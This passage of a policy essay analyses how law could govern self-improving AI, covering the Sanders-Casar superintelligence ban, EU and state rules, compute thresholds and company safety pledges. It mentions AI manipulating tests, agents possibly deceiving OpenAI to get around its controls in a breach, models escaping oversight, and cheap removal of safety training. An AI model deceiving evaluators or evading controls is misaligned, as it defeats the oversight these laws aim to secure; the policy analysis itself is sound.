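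In answer to Danks, legal duties should follow actual power over the system. The employee should have to do what one attentive person can do, such as raising the alarm about a message she has seen. Whoever decided to run 1,200 agents with so little supervision should bear the more serious duty, because they could have run fewer or waited for better monitoring. *Park*, the case of the supermarket president and the rats, already supports this approach, because it ties an executive's guilt to the authority to prevent the violation.

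One difficulty is that companies can divide power among so many people that nobody seems to have it. After the 2008 crash, senior people at British banks could say that a failure was someone else's responsibility. Since 2016, the banks have had to tell regulators what each senior manager is responsible for, and regulators can act against a manager who did not take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. A similar rule for AI developers would make it harder to shift blame to the person at the screen.

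Making a director responsible for stopping a system does not give the director the power to stop it. If nobody at the company could stop it, the director would only be someone to blame. People may also lose power gradually, as a self-improving system takes over more of the work, without anyone deciding to give it up. An engineer who notices that she can no longer follow what the system is doing may be unable to correct it, but she can still tell someone with the authority to halt the project. If that person lets it continue, they should be held responsible for what follows.

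## Can law reach a self-improving system before it exists?

If nobody could stop a superintelligence once it was running, law would have to apply before anyone built it. At that stage a government deals only with people, whom it can inspect, fine or imprison.

Acting early also makes the same penalty a much stronger deterrent. Take again the company worth $1 trillion whose model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in harm. Its expected loss from lawsuits after the disaster is $100 million. Now suppose that building the model were a crime punishable by dissolution, and that inspectors had an even chance of catching the company. Its expected loss would be $500 billion, or 5,000 times as much. In both cases the company can lose at most everything it owns, but a court can punish illegal building without waiting for the disaster.

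### What a training run needs

A large training run is hard to carry out in secret. Lawmakers in Europe, and now some in America, have set a threshold of 10^25 arithmetic operations. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs perhaps 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice, so a run of that size would take 10,000 of them about a month. The developer has to buy or rent the chips, arrange electricity and cooling, raise money and hire skilled people. The authorities can therefore look beyond the narrow supply chain that Miotti relies on. They can question the people who signed the power contract or approved the loan, and an engineer who fears prison can resign or report the project.

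Lawmakers can regulate these inputs or the resulting model. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, proposed regulating data centres through a bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). A data centre under construction is easy to find, but once finished it might serve hospitals as well as train a superintelligence. A rule about models need not affect the hospitals, but it requires inspectors to find out what a model can do. Sanders took this second approach in September.

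### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders introduced the Senate version, S. 5493, on 23 September. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, a day later, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

The Sanders bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, which it defines as either a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Stan, 2026, *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI*).

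Sanders and Casar's earlier summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed a broader definition, covering any system that could "match or exceed" people across "a broad range" of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The sponsors were wise to narrow that definition, because existing models arguably match people at translation, programming, mathematics and law exams, which is already a fairly broad range.

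Neither half of the final definition would be easy to apply in court. Lawyers would argue over whether to compare the system with an average person or with the best expert in each field, and nobody could safely test for the second half. Prosecutors would need something they could measure in a less powerful system. The bill therefore also bans "superintelligence precursor characteristics".

The bill lists six characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first, as quoted by the libertarian magazine Reason, is the "capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions three others: helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions. The bill would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with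 even one of the six, even if a company kept the system in-house.

The bill would also pause work on advanced AI, generally meaning systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. A new Secretary of Artificial Intelligence would adjust that number every year. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one they had not yet released. The pause would start immediately and end only when a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules.

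As under the 1962 drug law, government delay would keep products off the market instead of letting them through. A president who disliked the pause could not end it by leaving the department unstaffed, but could appoint people who would write weak rules. The pause could also hinder repairs, because a developer that found a dangerous flaw in a released model might have to retrain it, which is a modification. The department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, but setting it up would take months.

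After the pause, a company would need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before releasing anything to the public. The department could also order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

The bill's penalties depend on a person's role. Certain company decision-makers, and individuals with no connection to a company, could get up to 20 years in prison for reckless violations. Others could face a 10-year ban from the AI industry. This is fairer than what happened after the Uber crash in Arizona, because the decision-makers would face the heaviest penalty. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which would force them to dissolve and permanently stop doing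 business, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

Prison also helps with the judgment-proof problem, because an executive can serve a sentence whether or not her company could pay for a catastrophe.

### The sponsors' case

Sanders bases his argument on the companies' own statements. He told reporters that if their leaders acknowledge they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make the products more advanced. His office also pointed out that the major companies had said they would pause if their technology became hard to operate safely or advanced faster than their safeguards, and said that none had taken meaningful steps to back this up. That was a little harsh even in September, because OpenAI had already paused some of its training, but a company that pauses voluntarily can resume whenever it likes.

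Casar said relying on voluntary commitments, based on each company's own tolerance for risk, "is not how this works in any other industry". Some people inside the industry agree. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thought superintelligence might turn out wonderfully or terribly and did not want anyone "playing such games" with it. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path.

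Some people who fear superintelligence do not support the bill. The Alliance for Secure AI is one of the four nonprofits suing the developers, and its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, praised the sponsors for taking the subject seriously but said that "a more measured approach is necessary".

### Would it outlaw AI that people already use?

The most detailed criticism comes from Del Schlangen, writing in *Reason* in November. He points out that the bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it, so the bill's scope depends on the traits it lists. He then cites the press release announcing the bill, reprinted as Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. In it, the sponsors said that AI models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, both of which are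 listed traits. Schlangen concludes that, by the sponsors' own account, the bill would outlaw systems that the leading laboratories have already built.

He is very likely right. It is debatable whether Anthropic's models "greatly" accelerate research, but the bill also covers a system that can automate it. Claude "leads" about a quarter of Anthropic's research, according to the company's own rating. Some of the other traits are even easier to find, such as the ability to deceive humans, which a program that bluffs at poker has.

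The sponsors might reply that they partly intended the bill to cover existing systems. Casar said it would "immediately halt" the capacity of AI to develop new AI "instead of humans". If self-improvement is the path to superintelligence, it would be odd to exempt every system already on that path. But a legislator can want to halt a laboratory's research without criminalizing everyone who has a copy of a good coding model, and a ban on possession does both unless it has careful exceptions.

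Schlangen also objects that the bill would ban systems for what they could do instead of for harm they have done. This objection is weaker, because the law often bans very dangerous things before they cause harm. Since 2004 it has been a serious crime in the United States to possess the smallpox virus without official authority, even if nobody falls ill. But the smallpox statute defines its subject much better than the bill does. It covers the virus and any derivative with more than 85 percent of its gene sequence. A laboratory can check that, but nobody has a comparable test for the capacity to accelerate research.

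The loose wording could be hard to defend in court. In 2015 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that covered crimes involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury", partly because it left too much doubt about how much risk was enough. A defendant facing 20 years in prison would make the same argument about "could lead to". The list of six traits helps the government because it is more specific than the general phrase, but the defense would still dispute the meaning of "greatly".

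Schlangen dislikes that executives could go to prison for reckless violations as well as intentional ones. But requiring intent would protect almost everyone, because companies do not usually set out to create a system that deceives people. They train a model and find out afterwards what it can do. Recklessness covers an executive who knew there was a serious chance that the system would have a forbidden trait and went ahead.

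A developer that tests its system for a forbidden trait and finds it then knowingly possesses an illegal system. Unless the law protects developers that promptly report the trait and either remove it or shut the system down, some will choose not to test. Deliberately avoiding a test could itself be reckless, but proving why a company skipped one is difficult.

### What the new Congress could pass

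In early December neither bill had become law. The Senate version was before the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, and the House version before the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors will have to introduce them again.

They will find a friendlier Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their new majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. An NBC exit poll found that AI and data centres heavily influenced how more than half of voters chose. Incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special House panel on AI, which would take some of their jurisdiction.

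The Democrats are still four short of the 60 senators needed to end debate on most bills, so opponents could block a ban. President Trump told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence", so he would presumably veto a ban. Overriding the veto would take two-thirds of both chambers, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. A ban therefore needs either many Republican votes or a different president.

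Casar seems to have made the same calculation. He now talks about a "skinny bill" that would only stop recursive self-improvement from continuing unabated, and thinks it might attract some Republican support. A narrower bill would frighten fewer companies, but it would depend even more on a term the original leaves undefined.

Congress could also start by testing advanced AI. S. 2938, which the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would create a federal programme to do this. According to the text on congress.wiki, the programme would have to assess whether controlled systems could reach superintelligence or escape human oversight, and draw up options for preventing this, "including potential nationalization". The government would learn a lot from the programme, but AI development would continue in the meantime.

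### The dispute over licences

Requiring a company to get a charter and then approval for each advanced system is a form of licensing. The Trump administration's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models, although it includes measures against national security risks. In June, Trump instead created a voluntary process in which frontier developers can share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

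The two approaches could give officials much the same information, but only a licensing law lets them refuse approval if they object to what they find. The company then has to keep the model off the market or go to court. Officials in the voluntary process can only make requests, and a company that expects an unwelcome answer doesn't have to submit its model at all.

Critics of stricter controls say that slowing American development would weaken the country's competitiveness. Licensing can also favour established firms, which may welcome a licence that keeps competitors out, because a large company can afford a department to fill in applications and a small one often can't. Officials tend to get more blame for a disaster they allowed than for a useful product they held up, so they may be too ready to refuse. These are good reasons not to require licences for developing ordinary software.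 They have less force for a few companies spending billions of dollars on systems that they themselves describe as a possible threat to everyone, where a cautious person would want officials to err on the side of refusal.

An executive order binds federal agencies, and Congress can override it with a statute. The order and much of the debate concern release, but regulating a self-improving system at that point may be too late. A developer can keep a model unreleased for its own research and use it to build the next one without anyone's permission. The requirement to submit plans before development may therefore matter more than the requirement for approval at the end.

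### Europe's duties on providers

The European Union already has binding rules for the most capable models. Its AI Act, which became law in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce the systemic risks. The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission can apply these rules to a model below the threshold if it is as capable as those above it, and a provider can argue that a model above the threshold does not pose systemic risk.

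The accompanying code of practice, published in 2025, names loss of control as one of four risks that providers must always examine. It treats self-improvement and the autonomous development of other AI models as possible sources of that risk. Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties in the Act apply either way, and a company that doesn't sign must show another way of meeting them.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €50 billion in turnover could owe €1.5 billion. The Commission can also order a provider to restrict a model's availability or withdraw it from the European market. For a company that makes much of its money in Europe, withdrawal might cost more than the fine.

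The Act does not prohibit building a self-improving system, and most of its duties apply only once someone places a model on the European market. It excludes research, testing and development before then. A laboratory that trained a model in Texas and used it only to design a successor would probably have no duties under the Act until it offered a model in Europe. The evaluation might then come several generations late. The American bill avoids this gap by covering internal use.

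European law is also lenient towards people who alter a model. Under the Commission's guidelines, they generally become its provider only if the alteration uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. Researchers who undid a Llama model's safety training for less than $200 used a tiny fraction of that computation.

### Britain's bill

According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the British bill would curb AI that could seriously damage national security through its capability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". The bill would also provide for monitoring and restricting the precursors of such AI, create criminal offences punishable by large fines or imprisonment, and oblige the government to seek a global ban.

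ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* explains that Miotti's group drafted the bill with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer. Their definition avoids any argument about whether a machine is cleverer than people, which is an advantage over the first half of the American one. It would ban a system that could take over the police computers but allow a much cleverer one that was brilliant only at mathematics. But a fairly ordinary hacking program can "circumvent" an authority, so a court would have to decide how serious the damage needs to be. Inspectors would also struggle to show what a system could do to a government without letting it try.

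The bill has little chance of passing. It is a private member's bill, introduced by a parliamentarian who is not a government minister, and very few of these become law without the government's support.

### A threshold that goes out of date

Computation appeals to lawmakers because people can count it before a model exists. A developer knows roughly how many operations it has planned, and an inspector can check that figure against the number of chips and the electricity bill. But the public fears the capability, and the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling as researchers find better methods.

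In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that this amount had been halving about every eight months for language models, or falling a little less than threefold each year. If it falls exactly threefold each year, then after *n* years a developer can match a model trained with 10^25 operations using only 10^25 ÷ 3^n. After two years that is about 1.1 × 10^24 operations, far below the legal line.

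| Years later | Operations for the same capability | Time on 1,000 H100 chips | Rent at $2 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 289 days | $13.9 million |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 96 days | $4.6 million |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 32 days | $1.5 million |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 11 days | $510,000 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^22 | 29 hours | $57,000 |

The rent is an assumed price for the final training run and excludes salaries and failed experiments. The table also leaves out improvements in chips, so the real times and costs would fall faster than the table shows.

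The annual adjustment in the Sanders-Casar bill is meant to deal with this. To hold the banned capability constant, the secretary would have to divide the threshold by three every year. But the largest training runs keep growing, so even a fixed threshold covers more companies each year, and those companies would ask the secretary to raise it so that the law covered only the newest and largest models. Raising it makes sense if the law is meant for monitoring the frontier, but not if it is meant to keep a dangerous capability from existing, because the capability is just as dangerous when it takes less compute to build.

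Lowering the threshold also increases the number of people and organizations that inspectors must monitor. At 10^25 operations, they watch a modest number of rich companies. Five years later, they would have to look for anyone with $57,000, including university departments and some hobbyists. A threshold can hold back a given capability for several years, but eventually the authorities would have to monitor an intolerable number of people or stop trying to control that capability.

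Self-improvement would make a yearly review too slow. METR's estimates suggest that Anthropic's overall progress had roughly doubled in speed. If AI also doubled the speed of efficiency gains, developers would make two years of gains in one, and the computation needed for a given capability would fall ninefold between reviews instead of threefold. Each January, the secretary could set the threshold she expected to need in December, but she would have to know how fast methods were improving. The companies would have the best evidence, but they treat their training methods as trade secrets and do not always notice an acceleration themselves.

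Developers can also get more out of the same training run by training a small model on a large model's answers, or by letting a model run longer on each problem. The second method uses a lot of computation, but only after training, so it doesn't count toward the threshold.

In 2025 Aguirre, who described the slow chief executive, proposed limiting both, with a cap of 10^27 operations on training a system and another of 10^20 operations a second on running it. The second cap is roughly what 100,000 H100 chips could do at full speed. It would restrict how long and how fast a system could run, even if its training had complied with the first cap.

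His training cap is 100 times higher than the American bill's threshold for a pause. With efficiency tripling each year, in a little over four years a developer could use only 10^25 operations to match the strongest model he would allow today. His caps would therefore have to fall too.

Besides capping computation, Aguirre would make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine great autonomy, generality and intelligence, with more lenient treatment for systems that lack one of the three. A company that trained a system with all three using slightly less computation than the cap would still have to pay for the harm it caused. The two measures complement each other fairly well. Liability gives developers a reason to be careful below the cap, where the harm is usually small enough for them to pay for, and the cap guards against harm that no company could repay. They work less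 well together once a system trained below the cap can do enormous damage, because the developer could not pay for it.

### When does AI research become self-improvement?

A law against self-improvement has to define it, but the practice has no clear starting point. Since the 1960s, programmers have used compilers, which translate code into a form machines can run, to produce better compilers. At some AI laboratories, AI already writes most of the code. Banning any contribution by a machine would outlaw the whole industry's working methods, while a ban limited to machines working entirely alone would not cover anything done today.

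Four possible definitions of a self-improving system would treat three hypothetical laboratories differently. In the first, engineers ask a model for pieces of code and check what it writes. In the second, the model designs experiments, runs them overnight and reports the results, and the staff decide what to try next. In the third, the model designs and trains its own successor, and nobody reviews the work.

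| What the law forbids | First laboratory | Second laboratory | Third laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| A system able to automate or greatly accelerate AI research | Arguable | Yes | Yes |
| A system that builds better versions of itself without human input | No | No | Yes |
| AI that accounts for much of a doubling in the pace of progress | Depends on the results | Depends on the results | Depends on the results |
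| Starting a large training run that no named person has approved | No | No | Yes |

The first row is close to the bill. It depends on a *capacity*, so the law would apply to a model even if its owner used it only for tax software. AI research consists largely of programming, running experiments and analysing the results, and a model that does these very well for a bank will probably do them well for a laboratory. Banning the capacity could therefore come close to banning excellent general-purpose coding models.

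Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* used the second description to explain the process that Casar said he was targeting. A company could escape a ban worded that way by paying one person to click "approve" every morning. A prosecutor would go by the text of the bill, which differs greatly from this description.

The third resembles the threshold in Anthropic's own safety policy. It concerns speed, which is what people worry about, but the company's progress can be measured only after it has happened. Even experts who had the private data disagreed over whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold, and it would be hard to convict anyone on that evidence. The eight states that reportedly want a court order about self-improving models would have the same difficulty.

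A rule about acts, like the one in the last row, is easier to enforce because laboratories record who started a training run and when. Lawmakers could also require a permit before a company uses its newest model to develop the next one, or make Amodei's recommended wait of 60 to 90 days a legal minimum. They could cap the share of its computing power that a company spends on AI research, a limit Zuckerberg wants laboratories to adopt voluntarily. Inspectors could check that percentage without deciding what "improvement" means.

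These rules would miss some cases. Like the employee in front of the screen, the named person might approve a run she does not understand, so the law would have to specify what evidence she needs to see. A company could also make large gains through many small changes, none of which needed a permit. For a criminal offence, though, a rule that misses some cases is probably better than one that nobody can apply. Lawmakers could reserve prison for breaking the clear rules and use measurements of speed to decide when an inspector should visit.

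### Developers in other countries

A country can punish its own citizens and companies, but a self-improving system built elsewhere could do just as much harm. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement.

A national law can still affect developers abroad by closing the market to them, cutting off funding or controlling supplies. Europe's duties already apply to any provider that offers a model there, wherever the provider trained it. The American bill would ban acquiring or distributing a forbidden system and would prevent Americans from funding one. In 2020 the United States required foreign factories that used American technology to get a licence before making chips for Huawei, a Chinese company. TSMC, in Taiwan, stopped taking Huawei's orders because it needed American equipment and software.

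Each method has a weakness. A government that wants a superintelligence for its own use does not need foreign customers, and China has its own investors and chip industry. Chips also get past the controls. According to Lau and colleagues, Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, faces allegations that it helped supply restricted chips to China. The case has led to calls in Congress for stricter controls in the year-end defence bill.

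An American ban without an agreement would still gain some time, because the leading developers are American. If Amodei is right that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, a ban would delay a given level of AI by up to a year. The delay might be longer if Chinese companies have been learning from American ones, since they would have nobody to follow. But the United States would have given up its lead, and the delay would be of little use unless governments used it to negotiate.

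The sponsors know this, and their bill would require the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence. Sanders also urged Trump to discuss limits with President Xi during his visit in September. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked for a more modest agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards". That same week, Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

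An agreement on inspections would be easiest to reach soon. At present, inspectors from either country would look for a run that occupies 10,000 chips for a month. If efficiency keeps tripling every year, in five years they would have to find a run that 1,000 chips could finish in little more than a day.

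## What turns a stated hope of control into an enforceable duty?

A treaty with inspections may be years away, and for now most of the rules on how American companies train their best models are ones the companies wrote for themselves. Such a rule is only a stated hope of control if no outsider can make the company keep it. To be an enforceable duty, it has to pass five tests:

1. A particular person or company has to comply with it and answers for a breach.
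2. The standard is definite enough for a stranger to judge whether they complied.
3. Outsiders have a way to detect a breach.
4. A breach leads to a sanction that the duty-holder does not control.
5. The duty-holder is able to comply.

A speed limit passes the last test because every driver knows how to slow down, but a developer may not know how to control its system.

### Hopes about systems and promises about conduct

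When a developer claims to have a system under control, it may mean that training has given the system good aims. This belief could be true, but no court can enforce it because it does not require anyone to do anything. The developer may instead be promising that its staff will stop work if a test goes badly, and a legislature could make that compulsory.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, contains both a duty and a hope. Anthropic promises to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and anyone can check whether it has. It also expects to be able to argue strongly that its systems will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely, but it will not guarantee this, partly because AI may become better able to "detect and manipulate testing".

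Law can still make use of a hope about a system by requiring someone to check the evidence for it. A law cannot guarantee that a bridge will stand, but an engineer who opens one without checking the steel has breached her duty, even if the bridge never falls.

### Anthropic's conditional pause

Anthropic's policy used to be blunter. The company called its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund say the old policy also included a commitment to pause.

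Anthropic replaced it with Version 3.0 on 24 February 2026, reasoning that one company's pause might make the world less safe. The developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

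Anthropic's remaining pledges to delay depend on its competitors. If it has a "highly capable" model, or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that nobody else soon will, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. It may drop the delay once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it instead has strong evidence that *every* competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety, it will delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs.

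A model counts as highly capable once it crosses the threshold for automated AI research, and Anthropic announced in November that it had met this threshold. But Amodei also says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right, Anthropic will hardly ever have clear evidence of a comfortable lead, and the other pledge stops applying if even one competitor is reckless. Both pledges might therefore never apply, even if Anthropic made them sincerely.

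The person who led the rewrite defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post concedes that people could easily have thought Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". A commenter on the LessWrong version argued that if Anthropic had always meant its promise to depend on other developers, it could have written that down. The commenter also argued that the change from an unconditional policy to a conditional one was massive.

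The wording of version 2.2 supports the commenter. But the legal change was smaller than it looks, because no outsider could have forced Anthropic to pause under the old version either. The public did lose a clear standard for accusing the company of breaking its word.

Anthropic can also change the standard. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of the directors. The company revised the new policy four times between February and July, and two of the revisions changed the definition of the research threshold. It explained that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize", which is believable. Earlier, in 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its policy's three-month deadline, and the next version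 of the policy allowed six months. It wanted to avoid rushed testing, and it volunteered the information, but a company under a legal duty can't normally extend its own deadline after missing it.

The policy does better on detection. At least 200 employees see each risk report unredacted, staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, and an outside firm checks once a year whether Anthropic followed its own procedures. Outside experts must review a report if it covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out too much for readers to judge the risk. Anthropic's own officers, board or trust decide whether the public version leaves out too much. The trust must approve the reviewers, who cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. They can publish criticism as long as they don't reveal confidential information. As a reviewer, METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic over the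 research threshold, but it could not require the company to act on its objection.

### OpenAI's framework at its highest level

OpenAI's equivalent, the Preparedness Framework, has two main levels for dangerous capabilities. At "High", the company needs safeguards before it releases a model, and at "Critical" it needs them during development as well. Bilge (2026) writes for ControlAI in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* that the framework requires OpenAI to halt development if it builds a model with critical cyber capabilities. But the 2025 text requires a halt only until OpenAI itself has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet the Critical standard.

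The question became practical in August 2026, when OpenAI said it could no longer rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its GPT-6 Astra model. On 1 September, its post *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached that level. Two days later, OpenAI began releasing a version that refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI may have followed its framework fully, but outsiders can't tell, because that depends on whether the safeguards were good enough, and OpenAI judges that itself.

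OpenAI's arrangements for assessing its own risks are also disputed. In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July, only weeks after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI denied this, but the newspaper has not withdrawn its report. Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams now handle subjects such as cyber and biological risk (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI says they all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The team's former leader, Dylan Scandinaro, is staying to work on the implications of self-improving AI, according to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*.

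The work continues, though whether the team does depends partly on how one defines a team. But nobody outside OpenAI had a right to be consulted about the change, and the same was true of an earlier promise. In 2023 the company pledged 20 percent of its computing power over four years to research on controlling superhuman AI. It disbanded the responsible group in less than a year, and Bilge cites reporting that it never delivered the computing power. The percentage was a definite standard, but it did not help because no sanction backed it.

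### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee it all. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the text, including a promise to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

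The Accord creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

It is clear who signed the accord, but not what standard they must meet. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the government does not appoint the auditor and that there is no common method of testing. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the companies did not define who may carry out an assessment or what makes an assessor independent. An auditor could assess controls it had helped to design, or agree to leave out the worst risks. Desai's company sells audits of this kind and would probably gain from stricter rules, but the objection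 is sound, because a developer could keep the promise with a flattering audit.

The administration has since added some dates. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will also "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then. A journalist can now check on New Year's Day whether Meta has an auditor, but the only penalty if it doesn't is bad publicity.

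Detection is also weak in the voluntary pre-release reviews that Trump set up in June. A coalition that included ARI (2026), an AI policy group, asked him in September to publish the confidential framework for these reviews. Without it, the public could not know what a model had to do to pass.

A written law would not automatically remove this vagueness. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined OpenAI's proposed federal framework and found that its main requirements, including audits and evaluations of severe risks, depended on prerequisites it did not state. Lawmakers who tried to enact the framework as written would have to work out what had to be in place before anyone could comply.

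### Evaluators inside the building

In September, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing so without waiting for other companies. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. This promise could improve detection more than any other voluntary promise, because an evaluator working inside the company can watch a training run instead of reading about it three months later.

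How much an embedded evaluator achieves depends on the terms. METR's 11 weeks of research at Anthropic came close to embedding, but Anthropic still redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. An embedded evaluator could do better with a right to publish conclusions without permission, a right to report directly to a regulator, and a contract the company could not end over unwelcome findings. A company can refuse all three and still keep its promise to admit an evaluator. An evaluator who sees a dangerous run can stop it only if someone with the authority to halt it is required to act on the warning.

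### How statutes harden a promise

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes some of these promises compulsory. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold, and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Each must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, including risk from models it uses only internally. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

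This lets the state enforce a standard without inventing one, which suits a field where the companies know more than the legislature. But the developer still chooses the standard. The statute lists the subjects a framework must cover but sets no minimum level of safety. A developer can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version, with its reasons, within 30 days. The law may even encourage companies to promise less, since a vague commitment is harder to violate.

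A dispute over vague wording arose almost immediately. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also act autonomously for long periods. Anthropic may have avoided some disputes of this kind by addressing laws such as SB 53 in compliance frameworks separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, as a footnote to version 3.4 of the policy explains. California might therefore be unable to enforce a promise that appears only in the policy.

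SB 53 also protects whistleblowers and requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. But it defines these incidents narrowly. A loss of control counts if it kills or injures someone. The Hugging Face breach didn't kill or injure anyone, so it would probably count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

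New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature originally voted to forbid the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul brought the law much closer to California's. Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, and a new state office will oversee them. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

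Unlike the other two, Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits, starting in 2028. The delay gives auditors time to develop methods, but developers can train several more generations of models in the meantime. An audit law must also address Desai's question of who is fit to audit. California began to address this in autumn with laws that create a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

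The American fines are small. A $1 million fine is one millionth of the value of the trillion-dollar company in the earlier example, whereas a European fine can rise with turnover. The state laws probably matter more because they make it easier to discover when a company isn't following its own framework. A prosecutor can compare the company's conduct with the framework, and an employee who notices a gap now has somewhere to report it.

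### When a false safety claim is illegal

Even where no AI statute applies, federal and state consumer laws prohibit deceptive business practices. A statement can be deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. The federal inquiry into AI companies and California's suit against OpenAI both draw on such laws.

A deception case can turn a company's promise into a legal duty, as happened with Facebook. The Federal Trade Commission accused the company of deceiving users about their privacy, and in 2012 Facebook settled by accepting a binding order about its future conduct. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion over allegations that it had violated the order, a much larger penalty than any state AI law allows.

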